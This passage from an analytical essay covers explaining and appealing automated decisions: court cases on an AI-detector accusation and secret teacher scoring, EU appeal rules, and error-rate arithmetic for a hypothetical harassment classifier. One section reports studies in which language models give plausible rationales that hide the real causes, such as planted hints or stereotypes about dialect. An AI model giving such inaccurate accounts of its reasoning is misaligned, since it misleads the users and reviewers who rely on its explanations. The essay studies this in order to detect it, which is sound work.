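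A counterfactual may also be useful only to someone with the right background knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model rates a vegan patient as at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets are often low in iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron, so the pattern doesn't apply. Being told "you would not be high-risk if you weren't vegan" exposes the error only to someone who knows how diet, iron and thalassemia are connected. In another example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts. Showing the applicant the record would always reveal this mistake, while a counterfactual might reveal it only by luck.

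One proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and earlier disputes. The harassment platform could adapt this to its pre-check by letting a user who contests a removal submit five altered versions of the post. The limit would hinder evasion and make it harder for competitors to reconstruct the model.

These arguments bear on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU said that the main purpose of the explanation is to help people express their view and contest the decision, yet its example of an adequate explanation was a counterfactual. A counterfactual chosen by the credit agency might not have helped CK. It would be more useful alongside the data the agency held about her, which the GDPR already entitles her to see, because she could compare the two.

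### Whether the stated reasons moved the model

A platform that uses a language model can get a written rationale for every removal at almost no extra cost. These rationales are often fluent and cite the policy's provisions, as they did in the Bluesky study. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns against confusing a plausible rationale with a faithful one, which identifies what produced the decision.

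To test whether a model's explanations are faithful, researchers ask it a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, then examine the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint evidently mattered in those cases, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. Those models are now old, and reasoning models were still more faithful than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models gave answers driven by stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. That failure would do the most harm in moderation, because a model that removed a post based on its author's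 dialect would give an acceptable-sounding reason, such as a threat.

The problem also arises without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which frontier models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and gave reasoning for each answer. It also found cases in which the written reasoning left out important parts of the model's decision.

The rationale may come from a different system than the one that made the decision. If a small classifier removes the chess post and a language model then explains why, the language model has no access to the classifier's weights, so it can only suggest why somebody might remove such a post. The platform could make better use of the language model by asking it for an independent verdict, without revealing the classifier's decision, and sending the post to a reviewer if the two disagree.

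Judges' minds are no easier to inspect than a model, but a higher court can reverse a decision if the published reasons for it are bad. Similarly, a platform can adopt a model's rationale as its own position and restore the post if the rationale turns out to be false. The chess player can then get the post restored by showing that nobody threatened Marta's reputation, whatever happened inside the model. However, adopting the rationale doesn't address hidden discrimination or satisfy the CJEU's demand for the principles "actually applied", because both require evidence of what caused the decision.

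A reviewer can gather that evidence by changing the input instead of reading the rationale more closely.

| Test | What the reviewer does | What counts against the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Deletes the cited passage, then separately an uncited passage of the same length | The verdict changes no more often after the first deletion |
| Missing fact | Adds the fact whose absence the rationale mentions, such as a friendly reply from Marta | The verdict stays the same |
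| Unmentioned factor | Changes the dialect or the author's name and nothing else | The verdict changes |
| Reversed question | Asks whether the post breaks the rule and, separately, whether it complies | The model says yes to both |

Suppose reviewers run the deletion test on 400 removed posts. Deleting the cited passage reverses 260 removals (65 percent), and deleting the other passage reverses 100 (25 percent). The cited passages therefore account for a difference of 40 percentage points. Without the comparison, the platform would have attributed 65 percent of the removals to the cited passages.

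A small but careful experiment shows why the comparison is necessary. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had language models choose among several options and say what the profile of a rejected one lacked. One model, for example, rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one set of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected option significantly more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The effect wasn't significant in a second set of models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when added to the option the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. A verdict may therefore change after an edit only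 because the edit was made in a sensitive place. All the models were small and open, so the figures may not carry over to current frontier models, but the method does.

A true reason for a refusal can still be bad advice if it is incomplete. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to explain refusals under seven sets of written rules. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. A model mentioned only the assets, so the family could have reduced them, reapplied and been refused again.

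The condition for useful advice is simple to state. Let each $R$ be a set of facts that is enough by itself to cause a refusal, and let $C$ be the facts the explanation cites that the person could change. Acting on the explanation can succeed only if

$$C \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R,$$

so it must cite something from each independent reason. Among explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37 percent still left the applicant with no way to succeed by changing what they cited. The frontier models did far better, offering a possible way out in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, although six of nine runs with reasoning or frontier models fell below 80 percent when there were four or more. Asking the model to list every rule that caused the refusal generally helped. Checking only whether the stated reason was correct did not detect the problem.

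These were exact rules, for which Arunkumar V could calculate every reason. The platform has no such list for a classifier, but the same problem can arise. A post may contain both an insult and the victim's home address. If the notice mentions only the insult, a user who deletes it and reposts will get a second removal, and perhaps a suspension. The deletion test must also allow for this, because the verdict may stay the same after one true reason is deleted if another remains.

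### The case against a right to explanation

Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) found one in the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU has now reached the same conclusion. The court's ruling can't settle whether the right is useful, and in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) thought it was probably not the remedy people were looking for.

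The main philosophical argument for a right to explanation, developed by Kate Vredenburgh in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), appeals to informed self-advocacy, a person's interest in understanding and responding to decisions that shape their life. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reply that no such right exists in most cases. They think the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing the good in question than some alternative, whether the explanation concerns one decision, a whole system, or what citizens can reasonably accept. They also object that its defenders demand more justification from algorithms than from comparable areas of policy based on social science. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

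The chess post partly supports them. If the platform let any user have a removal reviewed by a person who reads the context, the reviewer would probably notice the joke without an explanation of how the model worked. Money spent on explaining the model might do more good if it were spent on reviewers. But the user still has to know which post came down and what the platform took it to mean, or they can't tell the reviewer what to look for. And because nobody can identify in advance the rare cases in which an explanation is the only safeguard, a duty that covers them has to be general. These are good grounds for requiring reasons that cost a fraction of a cent, but they don't do much to justify a detailed causal analysis of every removal.

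Cordasco and Véliz (2026) object on different grounds that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They argue that explanations that serve self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking, and that meeting both demands makes decisions less accurate where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They accept that legality, fairness and trust can still require explanations in particular settings. Their objection is weaker in the case of the harassment platform, which set its criterion when it published the ban. Legality also gives users a claim that doesn't depend on self-advocacy, because a person accused of breaking a rule can ask how they broke it.

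Technical explanations may not satisfy even legal experts. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), legal experts found standard machine-generated explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information. The study had only nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, but if experts struggled with these explanations, a platform shouldn't expect its users to understand them.

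### The least a platform should say

An adequate statement of reasons for the chess post would fit in a short message.

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| What the platform did | "We removed your post of 3 May. Your account is not affected." |
| The rule, in the version then in force | "Harassment rule, 1 March: no abuse aimed at a particular person." |
| The facts relied on | "The words 'You're finished, Marta'." |
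| What the system did not consider | "It did not read your earlier messages to each other." |
| Why the facts break the rule | "We read this as a threat to damage Marta's reputation." |
| Any other ground | "Nothing else in the post broke a rule." |
| Who or what decided | "Software removed the post. No person has read it." |
| How to challenge it | "You can appeal until 3 November and add anything we should know." |

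Most of this follows from Article 17. The statement of what the system did not consider goes further, and it may be the most useful line for a user with overruling evidence because it shows them what to send. The score is left out because knowing it was 0.93 would not help anyone argue about Marta. A counterfactual is also left out because users can ask for one when they appeal.

The best reason to require a fuller explanation is that the decision has higher stakes for the user. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of 5,000 removals a day, the work would take about 167 hours, cost 5,000 dollars and require another 21 reviewers. A model can draft those notices, provided staff regularly run the deletion test on a sample. But if the platform closes 100 accounts a day, a person could spend half an hour on each for 1,500 dollars. That person should write down their own reason before seeing the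 model's, because a fluent rationale may persuade them that a bad decision is right. The user should get a list of every post that counted towards the closure, and be told if retrained models disagreed about any of them.

Less detail is sometimes justified. For example, a platform has no reason to tell a spammer which phrase exposed a campaign. But the need to protect detection methods doesn't justify hiding what a post did wrong, so even a user who really has threatened somebody should learn which sentence the platform considers a threat.

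## Providing an appeal that can succeed

Suppose the chess player takes up the appeal offered in the notice and replies that Marta had just lost a game and the post was a joke. If the platform reruns the same classifier, the post will score 0.93 again and stay down. It will also stay down if a reviewer reads the reply but may correct only clerical errors. An appeal can succeed only if the platform has made four arrangements beforehand.

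| What an appeal needs | On the harassment platform | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A norm other than the score | The published ban on abuse aimed at a particular person | Rerunning the model settles every appeal, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion |
| A reviewer free to depart from the score | Somebody who did not make the first decision, has time to read the thread and can restore the post | The reviewer confirms the flag |
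| Evidence the user can use | The post, the passage that counted against it, and a chance to add context | The user can only insist that the decision was wrong |
| A clear burden of proof | A rule about who loses when the reviewer is unsure | The removal stands by default |

### A student accused by a detector

Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024 through a support programme for autistic students. That November he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course, after getting help from one of the programme's tutors. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero after Turnitin, which estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote, returned a score of 100 percent. Newby denied that AI had written the essay but, according to Oelze, said he had used the writing aid Grammarly. Oelze reported him for an academic integrity violation.

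Newby objected in writing and sent results from two other detectors that his parents had tried. Both put the chance of AI authorship at 0 percent. On 3 December Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, or the university would block his registration. He could appeal to Lacombe.

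The next day Oelze emailed Newby, surprised that Lacombe's office had not reached its own decision. The professor observed that the system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected a second time. Newby appealed, pointing out that he had not had an impartial hearing or an adviser. Two days later Lacombe refused the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

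Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled both the finding and the refusal in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. New York courts give private universities wide latitude over discipline. They ask only whether a decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. Marber found against Adelphi on both points, for these reasons:

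- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which the whole case rested.
- Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had none.
- The code also promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision on the preponderance of the relevant information, yet Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- One official had issued the finding and decided the appeal, which defeated the purpose of having an appeal.

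In Marber, the court did not decide whether Turnitin is accurate, whether a detector's score could ever be enough to convict a student, or who wrote the essay. The two favourable results mattered because the university had a duty to weigh them, whether or not the court believed them. If another university relied on the same score of 100 percent but allowed an adviser, weighed the contrary results and sent the appeal to a different official, its decision might well survive. Much of the judgment also rests on promises in Adelphi's own code, so a university that promised students fewer rights would have fewer to breach. The Supreme Court in Nassau County is a trial court, despite its name, so judges elsewhere need not follow its decision.

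The three detectors' results could not have settled the case. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, so 100 percent doesn't mean that the attribution is certain. When one detector returns 100 and two return 0, at least one is wrong, but the scores don't show which. Earlier drafts, the document's editing history, a conversation about the essay or the tutor's account would have been much better evidence. The court's opinion does not mention anyone at Adelphi asking for the tutor's account.

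### Teachers who could not check their scores

Newby could at least produce evidence of his own. In Houston, teachers had an elaborate hearing procedure and nothing to bring to it.

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. The system compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test results with the state average, then divided the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate was:

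$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{estimated effect on pupils' growth}}{\text{standard error}}$$

The school board rated a teacher ineffective if the index was −2 or lower. The result made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of the period and 30 percent in the last year. The district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

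A teacher facing dismissal in Texas could bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, present a case to a hearing examiner and argue before the board. But SAS kept its scoring software secret even from the district, which did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. If the district found a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for every school, which could change every other teacher's score.

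The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over traces of cocaine in their urine. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), an appeals court overturned the controllers' dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed the samples and they couldn't be tested again, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. The judge thought the teachers were in one respect worse off, because any competent laboratory can retest urine for cocaine but nobody outside SAS could recalculate a teacher's "effectiveness".

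The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets. But a public body that cannot give people due process while using a secret algorithm has to give up the policy.

The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer was free to disregard. The judge found it unbelievable that any officer would feel free to disregard the score the district used to identify bad teachers, given its targets for removing them. A platform that moderates harassment could put the same pressure on reviewers without telling them how to decide, for instance by marking them down whenever they disagree with the model.

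The judge let the due-process claim go to trial and gave the district judgment on everything else. Commentators sometimes overstate this result. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the court ruled against adopting the software and that the system led to the dismissal of twelve teachers. According to the opinion, the twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts before any termination proceedings. The judge used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had calculated the score correctly by its own method. The district won on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools.

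Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils were at particular risk of low scores, a major complaint that even a perfect recalculation would not have resolved. The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice end dismissals in Houston based on these scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

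The judge also rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too vague because it did not tell them how to get a better rating. He reasoned that teachers knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had general information about how the system worked. Civil rules need less precision than criminal ones, and a definite rule is not vague merely because it is unfair or prone to error. The system therefore passed the test of notice at the same stage of the case where it failed the test of contestability. The reasoning on notice is rather thin, because a teacher can know that a low score is dangerous without knowing what to do differently in class. But the criterion, raising pupils' results faster than the state average, was at least one that teachers could state in a sentence.

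Katyal describes a West Virginia case in which Medicaid funding for a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court found no "ascertainable standards", since she had no information about which factors the algorithm included. She was worse off than a Houston teacher who could not check the calculation, because she had no stated criterion under which to argue that the result was wrong.

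### Appeals inside and outside the platform

The constitutional rules in these cases bind public bodies, so they would not help a user of the harassment platform. In the EU, however, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept users' complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also complain that the platform left it up. The platform must reverse a decision when a complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise the process, but the article doesn't explicitly require a person to read every complaint.

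*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that platforms overturned around 30 percent. In February, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reported a consistent total of almost 50 million reversals. Appeals that succeed three times in ten are not a formality, but the figure can't show whether the other 70 percent failed because the platform was right or because its staff agreed with the software too readily.

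Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, and requires the platform to engage with that body in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, checks whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, interpreted in light of human rights. It therefore judges by a norm that exists apart from any classifier. Its reviewers need to see the content, so they request it from the platform and may decide for the user by default if it does not arrive within 30 days.

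Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, or 72 percent, the platform sent no content and the user won by default. Results for the rest varied by type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
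| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Accounts the platform suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Account suspension, the most serious penalty, got the least review. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but platforms often said they could not find the offending post or sent only the text of the user's profile. The Centre overturned 17 removals made under harassment and bullying rules, the closest match to the invented platform's ban, and upheld 23.

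The number of disputes has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports that users brought 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026, and that the Centre disagreed with the platform in 74 percent of the cases it could review. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

The 74 percent covers only decisions that users chose to dispute, presumably the ones that looked most wrong, so it doesn't show that platforms make mistakes in three decisions out of four. The rise from 59 percent in the previous report doesn't show that platforms have become worse, either. In the earlier period, almost three quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up, where they lose most often, so a further shift towards such cases could raise the overall rate by itself.

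The larger weakness is that the Centre's decisions do not bind platforms, and the Centre does not consistently learn whether platforms comply. It does report that Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude, and that TikTok followed a recommendation to restore a Romanian user's post and cancel the strike against the account. But a user who wins by default may still have no account. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers prepared and the European Commission published in November 2026, concludes that the system works and is developing, but lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five areas that need improvement.

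Fees are another of the five. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the scheme now rewards quantity over quality. They write from work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject, and platforms pay for these disputes whether they win or lose, but their history of the scheme is still useful. The scheme drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate. The outcome bound the platform, and users paid a fee that was refunded if they won. EU lawmakers dropped the binding effect, partly for fear of privatising the courts, and made the fee optional. All eleven certified bodies are now free to users, because a body that charges loses cases to those that don't.

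A refundable fee would deter weak disputes, but it would also deter small ones. Suppose a user has a probability $q$ of winning, would gain $v$ from a win, and pays a fee $f$ after a loss. Appealing is worthwhile only if

$$qv > (1-q)f, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{f}{f+v}.$$

With a fee of 5 euros, refunded if the appeal succeeds, a user who values a joke at 1 euro should appeal only if the chance of winning exceeds 83 percent. A user who values an account at 200 euros should appeal at any chance above 2.4 percent. The fee would therefore deter most people like the chess player, but very few people with hopeless cases about valuable accounts. Charging only users who have repeatedly lost appeals would target misuse more directly.

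### The right to contest an automated decision

EU users may have another way to contest decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

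These rights are broad, but the article doesn't specify what standard the human reviewer should apply, what evidence the person can see, or who has to prove what. It also doesn't provide an outside tribunal, though a person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, suggest that the article may cover more than removals and suspensions. Under the guidelines, a recommender system's choice of what to show people may count as a "decision" when it has serious consequences for someone. If the harassment platform's classifier quietly pushed a journalist's posts to the bottom of every feed, the journalist might therefore have a right to contest that.

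In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would list when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the change becomes law. The proposal would keep the right to human intervention, so its main effect would be to let companies automate more decisions at the first stage, which would make the quality of the appeal more important.

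### When the accuser hears the appeal

YouTube's Content ID has handled disputes over automated matches for longer than any of these laws has. Copyright owners supply reference files, and the system compares every uploaded video with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the owner, who can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its audience.

An uploader who disputes a claim sends the dispute to the copyright owner, who has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it. If the owner upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the owner then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal legal request for removal. Such a request can put a strike on the uploader's channel. The uploader may answer with a counter-notice, after which the owner must sue to keep the video down, and the court is then the first neutral party to examine the dispute.

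This has the same fault as Adelphi's procedure, yet uploaders won about 60 percent of 3.7 million disputes in YouTube's first copyright transparency report, which covers January to June 2021. The system had made 722 million claims, so people disputed roughly one in 200. The volume has since passed two billion claims a year.

The burden of proof probably explains much of the uploaders' success. On YouTube, a claim lapses if the owner does not reply within 30 days, whereas at Adelphi silence counted against the student. To win at the last stage, the owner has to make a formal legal statement and be prepared to go to court, which some owners will not do over a few seconds of background music.

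The design still discourages disputes. An uploader who is almost sure that a clip is lawful may prefer losing the revenue to risking a strike. YouTube's figures can't show how many uploaders made that choice, but some of the 99.5 percent of claims that nobody disputed must have been wrong.

| Appeal | Who decides | If the other side does not answer | Effect of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi's procedure | The official who made the finding | The student does not win by default | The university would change the record |
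| DSA, Article 20 | The platform, not by software alone | The user can go to an outside body or a court | The platform must reverse its decision |
| DSA, Article 21 | A certified outside body | Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user | The platform may refuse to comply |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person at the company | The user can complain to an authority or a court | The article does not specify |
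| Content ID dispute | The copyright owner | The claim lapses | The uploader keeps the video and its revenue |

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

A better procedure achieves little if reviewers adopt the machine's answer, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Automation bias is clearest when people monitor a system that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students in a simulated cockpit watched instruments that were always correct, and some also had a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments.

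Field evidence also suggests that human reviewers defer too much to machines. In Poland, a computer sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. When the London police tried live facial recognition, the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers judged 26 of them credible and managed to stop 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person. The officers exercised some judgment, since they rejected 16 alerts, but they still trusted the system too much.

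Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In one experiment they were more inclined to follow a bad rating when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background, although a later experiment with civil servants did not reproduce this. Reviewers with this bias would let some of the machine's errors stand and correct others, depending on whom the errors hurt.

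Unlike all of these, people who decide appeals have been told that the decision is wrong and why. The 30 percent reversal rate under Article 20 suggests that this helps. The clerk in the job centre had no argument to consider, while a reviewer who reads "we play chess together" knows what to look for in the thread.

Katyal proposes keeping the reviewer institutionally separate from the AI system that made the first decision, as courts are separate from legislatures. Separation would have helped Newby but not the Houston teachers, whose hearing examiner also had no way to check the score. Appeals Centre Europe is entirely separate from the platforms but often has nothing to review.

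The platform can measure how much its reviewers defer to the classifier. Staff take 200 removed posts that a panel with plenty of time has unanimously judged harmless, write a plausible appeal for each, and put them in the ordinary queue. For half of them, chosen at random, the reviewer sees the classifier's score. Suppose reviewers restore 86 of the 100 posts without a score and 61 of the 100 with one. Seeing the score then makes reviewers wrongly confirm 25 more removals per 100 posts, and the platform should hide it until they have written down their own view. Staff should also plant genuine abuse in the queue, because otherwise a reviewer who restored everything would appear to make no mistakes.

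### A right to test the system

The Houston ruling makes access to evidence part of a fair hearing, but only for people with a constitutional claim against a public body. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes extending this access to private decisions about jobs, credit, housing and online accounts. Stewart argues that an applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history" has an explanation but can't verify it, compare it with the treatment of similar applicants or find out whether a correction would change the result.

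Stewart supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Explanation quality made no visible difference, and all four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, and Stewart says they don't establish a causal effect. Lawyers seldom take cases they can't prove, and companies settle when the evidence is bad for them. One person did all the coding. The coding rule also produces part of the result, because in doubtful cases Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are better able to do.

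Six lawsuits against online platforms failed even though Stewart codes them as having full access, and Stewart blames Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The coding is doubtful because courts dismissed these lawsuits before the parties had exchanged evidence about the algorithms, and the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on grounds other than Section 230. Even so, Stewart is right that evidence does not help someone whose claim the law does not recognise.

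Under Stewart's proposal, a person has 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the system. They can then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case and see each score. The proposal does not require companies to hand over code or training data. In Stewart's example, an employer's software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The difference doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer then has to justify it. The company must run the test on the model version that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the presumption favours the person, as it does in court against a party that has lost relevant evidence.

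Code, test data and error records would each help different people. The Houston teachers needed the code and other teachers' data, because each teacher's score depended on the others'. Newby could have used records of how often the detector wrongly flags students who wrote their own essays. A user whose dialect the harassment classifier misreads would benefit most from records of earlier reversals, since 40 restored posts with the same phrase would be better evidence than an explanation. The chess player only needs somebody to consider the chess result.

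Companies will object to the cost. Stewart replies that Americans dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, equivalent to 4 percent of the consumers covered, at perhaps 5 to 10 dollars each. Appealing a removed post takes much less effort than disputing a credit-report entry, so the harassment platform should expect a higher rate. If users contest 20 percent of its 5,000 daily removals, running 50 test queries for each appeal costs 50 dollars a day in computing, and ten minutes of a reviewer's time for each costs 5,000 dollars. The testing therefore adds about 1 percent to the cost of human review, which Article 20 already requires to some degree.

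Secrecy is a weaker objection, because the person sees only scores, not the model. A company could cheat by running a better-behaved model in the test version, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators make unannounced checks.

The objection from evasion is much stronger, at least for harassment. Stewart is right that 50 queries are far too few to map a complex model, but an abuser looking for the decisive word in a twenty-word threat needs only twenty. Stewart is also inconsistent about content moderation, listing it once among the areas that should get limited or supervised access and once among those suited to direct access.

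For the platform, supervised access seems right. A user could name the features they suspect, such as dialect or a reclaimed word, and a case worker could test variations and report the result without the scores. More generous access suits credit and employment, where an applicant who discovers that a graduation year matters has learned about a defect in the system without gaining a way to hurt anyone.

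### Who loses when the reviewer is unsure

Many appeals will end in doubt, whatever the evidence. Adelphi's code called for a preponderance of the information, meaning that the finding should be more likely true than not. That standard would conflict with the harassment platform's removal threshold of 0.9, which implies that a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed piece of abuse. If a reviewer read the thread and the user's explanation and concluded that the post was 70 percent likely to be abuse, the post would stay down under a preponderance standard, even though the platform would never have removed it at that probability.

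The appeal should therefore use the same ratio of harms as the original decision. The removal should stand only if the reviewer, after hearing the user, still puts the chance of abuse above 90 percent. Closing an account does more harm than removing a post. If wrongly closing an account were 19 times as bad as leaving an abuser on the platform, the reviewer would need to be 95 percent sure. Reviewers can't estimate probabilities that finely, but they can follow an instruction to restore the post unless they are nearly certain.

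The platform should also have to produce the evidence only it holds, such as the post, the thread, the model version and the reason for the decision. If it can't, the user should win and get the account back, unlike after a default decision under Article 21. The user has to supply what only the user knows, such as the chess game. The reviewer needs some way to check what the user says, perhaps from Marta's replies in the thread.

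Marta is the best witness, and the appeal affects her too. If the platform restores the post and she did feel threatened, Article 20 lets her complain, provided she had reported it. But the platform should not write to her about every appeal in which a user removed for abusing her says they were joking, because a persistent abuser could use appeals to keep reaching her. It can ask for her account once, when she reports a post or when the software first removes one aimed at her, and keep her answer for any appeal.

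## Setting and proving an error rate

An appeal corrects one decision. The platform also has to choose how many wrong decisions it will tolerate overall, and show a regulator that it stays within that limit. Both tasks are difficult, mainly because harassment is rare.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a day's million posts are harassment. The classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 999,000 permitted posts. It makes 900 correct flags and 4,995 wrong ones, so only about 15 percent of its 5,895 flags are correct.

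The 90 percent is the classifier's recall, the share of violations it catches. The 0.5 percent is its false positive rate, the share of permitted posts it flags. The 15 percent is its precision, the share of flags that are right. If $v$ is the share of all posts that break the rule, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rv}{rv + f(1-v)}.$$

When $v$ is tiny, there are so many permitted posts that even a small $f$ produces more wrong flags than right ones. Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of flag, but not equally.

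| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Abusive posts flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Abusive posts missed | 100 | 300 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Precision | 15% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. A program that never flagged anything would also be 99.9 percent accurate.

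Precision depends on how common harassment is among the posts the classifier checks. Perhaps 20 percent of the posts that users report are harassment. If the classifier had the same recall and false positive rate on those posts as at the looser threshold, its precision would be 98 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a platform that then scans every post and gets 15 percent. The false positive rate would probably be higher among reported posts, because harmless posts that people report tend to look more abusive than most. The rarity of real suspects may also help explain why five in six matches were wrong when EU states screened air passengers.

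Rarity affects the meaning of the score too. The removal threshold of 0.9 fits the platform's nine-to-one ratio of harms only if a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of abuse. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on a set in which half the posts were harassment, so that it would have enough examples to learn from. Its scores are then probabilities for a world in which half of all posts are abusive. For the real platform, somebody has to multiply the odds by 1/999:

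$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1}{999}$$

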